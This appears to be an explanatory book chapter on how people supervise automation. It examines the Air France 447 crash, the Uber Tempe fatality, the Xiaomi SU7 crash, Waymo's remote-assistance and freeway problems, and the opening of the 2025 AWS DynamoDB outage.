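On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot had disconnected four minutes and 23 seconds earlier. Search teams took almost two years to find the wreck, 3,900 metres down, and recover the flight recorders. The main account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator. The BEA had about 1,300 recorded measurements from the aircraft and two hours of cockpit audio, so there is little doubt about what the crew did, though why they did it is much less certain.

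### How ice disconnected the autopilot

An aircraft measures its airspeed by comparing two air pressures. A forward-facing tube called a Pitot probe senses the pressure of the air rushing into it, and small ports in the fuselage sense the pressure of the surrounding air. A bigger difference means a higher speed. The A330 has three Pitot probes, each supplying an independent speed reading. Heaters keep them clear, but in high storm clouds ice crystals can collect inside a probe faster than its heater can melt them. The pressure in the probe then drops, and so does the speed reading. The probe usually clears within a minute or two.

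This is probably what happened to flight 447 as it crossed the belt of storms near the equator at 35,000 feet. The captain had left for a rest break eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right-hand seat was responsible for flying, and a more experienced copilot in the left-hand seat was monitoring. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and the system that controlled engine thrust disconnected a few seconds later.

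The aircraft was in good order, its engines were running normally and the turbulence was light. In a simulation of about the first 50 seconds, with nobody touching the controls, the aircraft gradually rolled left but its altitude changed little.

The false speeds also changed how the controls worked. An A330 pilot moves a small sidestick, and computers move the control surfaces in response, following a set of rules called a control law. Under the usual rules, "normal law", the computers keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in which it can fly safely. The aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. This protection requires plausible speed data, so Airbus had programmed the computers to switch to "alternate law" if the speed reading fell by more than 30 knots in a second. In alternate law the stick controls the nose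 much as before, but the aircraft responds differently in roll. The computers no longer prevent a stall and only warn the pilot of one, with a voice repeating "stall" followed by a noise like a cricket.

### The last four minutes

The times below are in seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

| Seconds | Altitude (feet) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 | The aircraft rolls to the right. The flying copilot takes the controls, corrects the roll and pulls the nose up. |
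| 5 to 8 | Climbing | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time. |
| 11 | Climbing | The monitoring copilot says, "we've lost the speeds". The nose is rising towards 11 degrees, from about 2.5 in cruise. |
| About 30 | 37,000 | Asked several times to descend, the flying copilot lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. |
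| 46 | 37,500 | The stall warning starts again and continues. The flying copilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| About 60 | Near the peak of 38,000 | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots. |
| 92 | Falling | The monitoring copilot takes control. The flying copilot takes it back almost at once, without saying so. |
| 97 | 35,000 | The captain returns. Within seconds the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. |
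| About 132 | Falling | The flying copilot lowers the nose. The speed readings and the stall warning return. |
| 207 | Approaching 10,000 | The flying copilot calls out the altitude. |
| 222 | Falling | Both copilots move their sticks at once, and the flying copilot hands over control. |
| 263 | 0 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up, falling at almost 11,000 feet per minute. |

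A stall has nothing to do with the engines stopping. A wing's lift depends on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Tilting the wing further increases lift up to a certain angle, beyond which the airflow breaks away and lift decreases. In level flight the lift has to equal the aircraft's weight, which the BEA expresses as:

*mg* = *K* × *p* × *C* × *M*²

Here *mg* is the weight, *K* a constant for the aircraft, *p* the outside air pressure, *M* the speed relative to the speed of sound, and *C* the lift coefficient, which depends on the angle of attack. As the aircraft climbed and slowed, *p* and *M*² both fell. Staying up at 38,000 feet and 185 knots required about twice the lift coefficient used in cruise, more than the wing could supply.

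Planes fly closer to a stall at high altitude, and in cruise flight 447 was only about 1.5 degrees below the angle of attack that would set off the stall warning. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle of attack but loses altitude. The crew had plenty of altitude, but the copilot who was flying mostly kept pulling the nose up.

An aircraft can stall without feeling or looking as if it is diving. Just before impact, flight 447 was falling about as fast as it was moving forward, so the air was coming from roughly 45 degrees below the horizon while the nose pointed 16 degrees above it, giving an angle of attack of about 60 degrees. The A330 did not display this angle to its pilots. They could see a raised nose and, for much of the time, engines at high power, which normally mean a climb, but also an altimeter reading that was dropping very fast.

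Some of the automation was still working. After the continuous stall warning began, it moved the adjustable surface on the tail to a strongly nose-up position over about a minute, in line with the pilot's stick inputs, and the surface stayed there until the end of the flight.

### Noticing, understanding and skill

The pilots noticed the disconnection at once because it set off a loud alarm, and within about ten seconds both had remarked on the speed readings. They had also been attentive beforehand. They had discussed the weather and the outside temperature, turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid a storm, and warned the cabin crew about turbulence. The monitoring copilot was slow to notice the climb, but when he did, he told his colleague to go down.

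The crew's understanding was much worse. They knew that the speeds were wrong and that the control law had changed, but they did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which would have been simple to apply. At a given weight and altitude, a particular nose position and thrust produce a predictable speed, so a crew can fly safely without a speed reading by setting both to known values. Later the crew failed to recognise the stall, even though the stall warning sounded for 54 seconds.

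The captain of flight 447 was in a poor position to help. He walked into the cockpit as the airspeed readings disappeared and the stall warning stopped, with less than three minutes left before impact. At Three Mile Island, the supervisor who first tried something new had also just arrived, but he had a control room full of working gauges.

The flying copilot handled the aircraft poorly from the start. The BEA describes his nose-up inputs as abrupt and excessive, and at first he moved the stick almost from one side to the other while trying to level the wings. In the previous six months he had flown 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, so he had probably had little practice at flying by hand. But it is less clear that he had lost a skill, because there is no sign that he had ever practised flying an A330 by hand at cruising altitude in alternate law.

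### What the crew had practised

All three pilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in an A330 simulator in the previous 15 months, the flying copilot four months before the accident. The exercise was set shortly after take-off, and the simulated aircraft stayed in normal law with no alarms because all the speed readings were wrong in the same way. Pilots interviewed by investigators said they knew what was coming in the exercise and felt little or no surprise. On flight 447 the same problem occurred at 35,000 feet, at night, with the autopilot alarm, a change of control law and a series of fault messages. The crew had learned a procedure from the exercise, but not how to recognise when they needed it.

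Their stall training had similar gaps. Pilots learn stall recovery in light aircraft, and the flying copilot also held a glider licence. On airliners, though, he had practised only the approach to a stall, at low altitude, when he qualified on the Airbus A320 in 2004. Neither the A330 conversion course nor the airline's refresher sessions covered it again. The procedure at the time told pilots to apply full thrust while reducing the angle of attack, and to expect to lose very little height. That works near the ground, but engines have much less spare power in thin air.

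Simulators could not have filled this gap in training, because their manufacturers had no flight data for a fully developed stall and the machines did not behave like a real aircraft once it had stalled. Airbus's training manual for crews stated that the flight-envelope protections made training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary. This is an unusually clear example of Bainbridge's irony. Pilots did not practise recovering from an upset because the automation was supposed to prevent one, and then the automation stopped protecting the aircraft.

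### Thirteen flights that ended safely

The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and in 12 the aircraft changed to alternate law for the rest of the flight. The longest continuous loss of speed readings was three minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than on flight 447. All 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelopes and, apart from some deliberate descents, within about 1,000 feet of their altitude.

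As far as the recordings and the pilots' accounts show, none of these 13 crews carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure either, and four did not correctly identify the problem. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights. The bureau compared statements from crews in 17 similar events and found that many had thought the warning was inconsistent with their situation. Some of the 13 crews descended after hearing it, which was safer than climbing.

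So it was normal for pilots to miss the procedure and doubt the stall warning. Flight 447 differed because its crew made large nose-up inputs that continued long after the first shock. Most of the other pilots roughly held their existing attitude or descended slightly, and waited for the airspeed readings to return.

A similar incident outside this sample occurred in November 2003. Iced probes disconnected the autopilot of an A330 belonging to the Brazilian airline TAM, and both pilots pulled up, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose by eight degrees. When the stall warning sounded they pushed down hard, and the aircraft pitched violently for four minutes but stayed within 600 feet of its altitude. The initial mistake was therefore not unique to the copilot of flight 447. Failing to correct it was much rarer, though a sample of flights that all landed safely can't establish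 how rare.

### Why he pulled up and nobody recognised the stall

Crew error is the simplest explanation, and the flight recorders clearly show many errors, but that does not explain why three qualified pilots made them. The climb came mainly from the flying copilot's inputs, not from turbulence. The monitoring copilot gave vague instructions and twice turned back to the fault messages before the flight path was stable. The captain had not clearly divided the work between the two copilots or told them how to cross the storms, and he had left the less experienced one as his deputy.

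Startle explains the first few seconds well. It is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm, and it can cause jerky movements and disrupt thinking. Surprise is a related state that arises when events do not match expectations, and it often lasts longer. The copilot flying the aircraft had been uneasy about the storms and had repeatedly suggested climbing above the clouds. Then the autopilot disconnected, and within two seconds the aircraft had rolled by more than eight degrees. His display also falsely showed a loss of more than 300 feet, because an iced probe slightly distorts the altitude reading. He could have pulled back on the stick in reaction to any of this.

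It is harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling back on the stick. The BEA could not determine whether he was following his earlier plan to climb, concentrating on the roll, or overwhelmed. It found evidence against a purely physical cause. His seat was in a suitable position, and during the control check before take-off he had moved the stick sideways without also pulling it back.

The displays gave him poor information at critical moments. The flight computers' specific check for iced probes triggered the change to alternate law, but no cockpit message stated that the speeds were unreliable. The fault display instead listed the consequences, including a maximum speed but no minimum. Pilots learn to fear flying too fast, and raising the nose is a natural way to slow down. Around the time the continuous stall warning began, the arrow that predicts the aircraft's speed probably also showed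 it accelerating, because the thawing probe had made the speed reading jump upwards.

The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that guide the pilot towards a target, may have made matters worse. It disappeared and came back several times. By the time the continuous stall warning began, its target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Crews are supposed to switch the bars off when speed readings are unreliable, but neither this crew nor any of the 13 earlier crews did. Nobody knows whether the copilot was following the bars. At one point he did lower the nose, when the bars indicated nose-down and his colleague was asking him to descend.

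The stall warning also had a flaw. If all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silence the warning. This prevents false alarms, since the sensors need a strong airflow, and the designers could reasonably assume that an airliner would never fly that slowly. But in the deep stall, the air met the speed probes at such a steep angle that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning restarted, so the correct action seemed to cause a stall.

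This could have confused anyone and may have spoiled a chance of recovery, but it can't have caused the stall, which was already well developed when the warning first cut out. The signals were also not consistently reversed. The warning came on ten more times, and twice it returned as the copilot pulled the nose up.

An earlier interruption may have mattered more. The two short bursts of the stall warning in the first ten seconds should have lasted longer, but ice had made the computers underestimate the aircraft's speed, and the warning threshold is higher at lower speeds. The monitoring copilot asked "What is that?", probably about this sound. By the time the long warning began, the pilots may already have dismissed it as another symptom of the faulty speeds. People under heavy workload can also fail to notice a warning sound, especially if it contradicts what they see.

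Critics of Airbus often point to the sidesticks, which do not move together, though linked controls do not prevent this kind of accident. With linked control columns, the monitoring copilot on flight 447 would have seen and felt his column coming back. Instead, in the dark, he had to infer his colleague's inputs from the instruments, and he evidently thought for a while that the climb was being corrected when it was not. But in 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 with linked columns also stalled. Misled by iced probes into thinking they were flying too fast, they pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and then mistook the stall warning for high-speed shaking.

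### A known fault, and an assumption about crews

Airbus and the regulators knew before the accident that the probes could ice up. Between February 2005 and March 2009, airlines told Airbus of 16 incidents in which water or ice had probably blocked at least two probes in cruise, nine of them in 2008. The certification rules required probes to be tested against supercooled water up to 30,000 feet, but not against ice crystals at the altitudes where these incidents happened. Airbus's own, stricter standard included ice crystals, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft might meet.

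In 2007 Airbus recommended replacing the kind of probe fitted to flight 447 with a newer model from the same manufacturer, Thales. After two incidents, Air Caraïbes decided to change the probes on all its A330s, and its letter about the incidents reached the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in September 2008. On 30 March 2009, two months before the accident, EASA wrote that the evidence did not justify making the change compulsory. Thales had found in tests that February that the newer model performed better in ice, but the tests do not show that it would have stayed clear of ice on flight 447.

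Airbus and EASA classed the fault as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because a procedure and training for it existed. The crew was therefore the safeguard that made a known weakness in the equipment acceptable. The earlier incidents contained evidence that this safeguard did not work as intended, since crews were landing safely without having used the procedure, but the good outcomes made this easy to overlook. This is the most useful finding for designers of systems with a human backup, because it could have been discovered before anybody died.

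### What changed afterwards

In August 2009, EASA ordered airlines to remove the type of probe fitted to flight 447 from their A330s and A340s. European certification standards have covered ice crystals since 2015.

The BEA made 41 recommendations, many of them about training. It wanted pilots to practise manual flying and stall recovery regularly, including at high altitude, and to become familiar with all the control laws. It also wanted training to include surprise and simulators to be more realistic. Regulators took up much of this. In 2010, manufacturers and regulators had already begun changing the standard response to a stall, so that pilots would lower the nose first instead of giving priority to minimising the loss of height. Since 2016, European airlines have had to train pilots regularly to prevent and recover from unusual attitudes. US airlines had until 2019 to start training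 pilots in full stalls, on simulators that better model how a stalled aircraft behaves.

The bureau's recommendations on the cockpit had less visible results. It asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, and to review how flight directors and stall warnings behave when speed readings are lost or very low. Neither EASA nor its US counterpart later required an angle-of-attack display in all airliners.

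### The manslaughter case

The French manslaughter case against Air France and Airbus has lasted 17 years. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found that they had been negligent, but could not establish with certainty that their negligence had caused the crash.

After an appeal trial in 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal of Air France and Airbus on 21 May 2026. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The trade magazine Airways reports that the court called the accident a "foretold catastrophe", which the companies could have prevented by acting sooner on known risks, including probe icing and inadequate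 pilot training.

The ruling does not necessarily contradict the BEA, even though the bureau's list of causes consists mostly of things the crew did or failed to do. The BEA investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and a pilot's mistake can be a cause of a crash even if the responsibility lies with those who trained and equipped him. The ruling is not final, and both companies said they would appeal. Airbus (2026) announced that it would go to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and pointed out that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal.

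## Automated cars, from the 2018 Tempe crash to robotaxis

The crew of flight 447 had more than four minutes to work out what was wrong, but someone supervising an automated car may have only two or three seconds, and the car may give no warning.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. ABC15, a Phoenix television station, calls it the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous test vehicle. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. The system did all the driving, while a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation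 Safety Board (NTSB) report on its investigation, reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video.

### The last six seconds

The car located objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was on its second lap of an 11-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The speed limit was 45 mph, the road was dry and the street lights were on.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classed Herzberg, and the path it predicted | What else happened |
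|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Vasquez has just looked down |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, stationary | |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, stationary | |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | The car comes out of a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, stationary | |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane | |
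| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | Steering around is no longer possible. The software holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | 43 | No change | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | No change | An alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | No change | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disconnects the system |

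Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, mostly because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction.

### Why the software misjudged Herzberg's path

Radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the crash but did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

To predict an object's path, the software first sorted the object into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then assigned a goal typical of that class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane. It combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a likely path. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

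Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right, and her successive positions would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her.

Uber's engineers had also not allowed for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk, and the software assigned such pedestrians no goal. It could still use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict a crossing, but only if it continuously classed the person as a pedestrian, and it never classed Herzberg as one.

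Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had trained the drivers with motorised dummies that imitated such pedestrians, but had left this hazard out of its software.

### Why the car did not brake

Developmental software often reports hazards that do not exist, and Uber did not want its cars to brake violently for them. Its engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 percent of gravitational acceleration, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the driver a chance to take over, but it did not alert the driver when that second began.

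When the second was up, the software braked if braking within the limits could still prevent a collision. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared throughout the last 1.2 seconds, it would have reached Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39. Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough to achieve this, because the software also limited how fast braking could build up, and the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration. Uber later removed the delay and quadrupled the limit.

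The design relied on Vasquez to deal with the emergency, yet the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Earlier in the trip, she had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was disconnecting. That was fast enough for a routine handover but would have been far too slow in this emergency.

The Volvo also had its own collision-avoidance system, which could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands.

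Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. The standard system would therefore probably have handled this situation better than the experimental one that replaced it.

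### The safety driver and her employer

Vasquez had placed her phone low in the centre console, and records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let drivers record unusual events, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time.

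The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her more slowly. Drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane in a curve, so even an attentive one might not have noticed her until the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact. That driver would have had about two seconds to start braking hard and still stop in time. A driver who noticed her when the radar first detected her would have had about three and a half seconds. Police who re-enacted the scene at night could see an officer in dark clothes from 637 feet away, but their car was going 5 mph and they were looking for the officer.

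The agency called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The term fits, even though she was watching television at work against a rule that could get her fired. There is evidence that other drivers behaved the same way. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number of violators was probably higher, because Uber seldom checked the cameras facing its drivers, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation.

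The drivers also had little reason to expect a serious failure. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving.

Candidates for safety driver had to be at least 21, with one to three years' driving experience and a reasonably clean recent record. None of these criteria measured how well they could watch a car drive itself, which is a different job from driving. Successful candidates then trained for at least three weeks, in the classroom, on a closed course and on the road.

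Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving time, with up to four and a half hours between compulsory breaks. Even though a city street offers more to look at than a laboratory display, that is far longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective watching.

When Vasquez started training, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The driver no longer had a colleague who could help watch the road and who would have noticed her watching a television show. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety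 plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

### The finding on cause and the conviction

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

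One can fairly object to this order, because Vasquez's inattention was the most immediate cause and she could have prevented the death by doing her job. But research had shown long before 2018 that people monitor reliable automation badly, as the agency's report explains at length, so a company that makes a person the last safeguard has to plan for inattention.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and on 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Newsday (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The flight 447 case had almost the opposite outcome. The appeal court held the two companies solely responsible, although all three pilots had died, so prosecutors could not have charged them.

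Uber stopped road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it took into account that pedestrians might cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

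The NTSB wanted federal regulators to require safety reports from every company testing automated cars, and it wanted Arizona to approve companies' applications before testing began. When the car hit Herzberg, Arizona did not require companies to apply if their test cars had a safety driver on board.

### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

Many ordinary cars now have driver assistance that steers and controls speed on highways while the driver supervises. At about 10:44 p.m. on 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car using such a system hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and caught fire. All three occupants died. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h, according to a company statement reported by Caixin Global (2025). Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway.

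The driver had switched the assistance on less than 20 minutes earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that the car had issued alerts because the driver did not appear to be holding the wheel. The system then detected an obstacle, sounded a warning and began to slow the car. The driver took over within a second, steering and braking, but the last recorded speed was still 97 km/h.

Reports differ on how long the driver had. China Daily quotes Xiaomi as saying the car hit the barrier the second after the driver reacted, while KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* gives three seconds between the takeover and the impact. Global Times cites a log released by Xiaomi that puts the warning two to four seconds before the collision, which covers both versions. All these figures come from Xiaomi, which had an interest in showing that its system warned the driver and that the driver was in control at the end.

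Even on those figures, the warning came very late. At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres each second. A driver who reacted in one second and then braked as hard as a dry road usually allows would need about 100 metres to stop. Judging by its recorded speeds, the SU7 travelled between roughly 60 and 120 metres after the warning, so the driver could have stopped in time only if the true distance was near the top of that range. Steering around the barrier might have taken less time, but the driver would first have needed to understand the layout of the roadworks.

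In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance systems as "autonomous driving" and tightened control of their software updates. In September it published a draft mandatory standard that would require these systems to monitor whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. That month Xiaomi recalled almost 117,000 SU7s to update their highway assistance, because it might not adequately recognise or warn of some extreme situations.

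### How long it takes to regain control

The SU7 driver took over quickly as measured by computer logs, which record a takeover when the driver turns the wheel or presses a pedal. A driver may do either before knowing what is ahead or how hard to steer.

In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. On average, drivers made their first response about 2.7 seconds after a warning or hazard. Averages in individual conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20, and drivers were slower if they had been using a handheld device. An attentive driver in Tempe would have had two to four seconds to respond, so an average response would have left little or no time to spare.

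Drivers take much longer to regain steady control. In a 2014 simulator experiment at the University of Leeds, Natasha Merat and colleagues switched off the automation and measured how well drivers kept their position in the lane. Their lane position took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize. Drivers could steer before then, so this is not the minimum time needed to avoid a crash, but it suggests that they drive worse than usual for the first half-minute after taking over.

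A more recent meta-analysis, by Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia (2022), combined 51 experiments. Drivers took over less well if they had been doing something else, particularly something that used their eyes or hands. Surprisingly, they found only weak evidence that giving drivers less time made their performance worse. Most of this research uses simulators, where participants are in no danger and often know that a takeover is coming. Drivers on real roads may therefore be slower, although fear might speed some of them up.

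United Nations rules cover cars that let the driver stop watching the road on motorways. After such a car asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. That is enough time for most drivers to take the wheel, though perhaps not to settle into driving. Drivers get those ten seconds only if the car detects the problem that far ahead, which neither Uber's software nor Xiaomi's did.

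### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

If people cannot take over in time, a company can automate less, or it can stop relying on them to take over at speed. Alphabet's Waymo has done the second. Its robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and if the software cannot determine what to do, it can stop the car and contact a remote employee. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes these "fleet response" agents, who respond to queries sent by the car about a particular situation.

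An agent who receives such a question is completely out of the loop because they have seen nothing of the journey. But when the car is stationary, the agent has time to look around through its cameras, and Vasquez and the SU7 driver did not have that time. However, the car may block the road while it waits.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests came faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

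For example, suppose 1,000 cars each send one question an hour to remote agents, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, about eight agents will be busy. If a power cut makes every car send ten questions an hour, the company will need more than 80. Human drivers also cause delays at junctions where the traffic lights are out, but they don't have to wait for an agent from a shared pool.

At least three Waymo cars obstructed the emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a later city hearing. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the electricity company's site that had caused the power cut. Waymo apologised and said that the surge had also slowed its answers on the phone line for emergency crews. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford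 Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software fault in the cars. That seems right, since the designers intended the cars to stop and ask for help but had not planned for so many to do so at once. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would revise them and give the cars information about power cuts. The power cut also hit mobile networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), and a car without a connection cannot reach an agent however many are on duty.

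New California rules followed in April 2026. Sierra Daily News reports that they set standards for remote staff and let emergency officials close an area to driverless cars. Companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave or avoid such an area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

Remote help works less well when the software does not detect a problem. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from running driverless cars on freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says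 its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

The department acted because the problem kept recurring. Waymo had paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May and begun to restore them in late July. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall notice described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

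A safety driver would probably have noticed the cones and might have had several seconds to steer away. A passenger in the back seat may also notice them but cannot steer. But a company can correct a software error in every car at once, which it cannot do by retraining one safety driver. The incidents after the update show that the first correction may not work. In November Waymo issued two recalls covering its closed-lane problem and its cars' failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls applied to all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

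### Rare failures and routine safety

Waymo's cars nonetheless have a good record in ordinary driving. The company compared its crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those expected of human drivers in comparable conditions. Sataua reports that Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent. These percentages measure different kinds of crash, so they need not agree.

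Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautioned that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so its record over past miles may not reflect how the current system performs. Waymo probably drove most of those miles on city streets, because it started offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025.

Crash statistics also miss some of the harm from rare failures. For example, they don't count an ambulance stuck behind a stationary robotaxi for 40 minutes. The record is also still too short to show much about deaths. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average human driving would produce about three deaths in 270 million miles, and a single bad accident could change the comparison. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, and on city streets it is a good reason to replace the driver,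 even though the replacement sometimes fails in ways that an attentive driver would not.

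## Engineers supervising automated software and AI agents

Robotaxi companies have moved the supervisor from the driver's seat to an office. Engineers who run large internet services have worked this way for years. Software changes the services faster than anyone could follow, and the engineers step in when it fails.

One such failure began late on 19 October 2025 in the northern Virginia data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers and databases to other companies. It lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events in Pacific Daylight Time.

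### Two programs and an empty address record

Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and they change whenever machines fail or AWS adds capacity, so AWS automated the updates.

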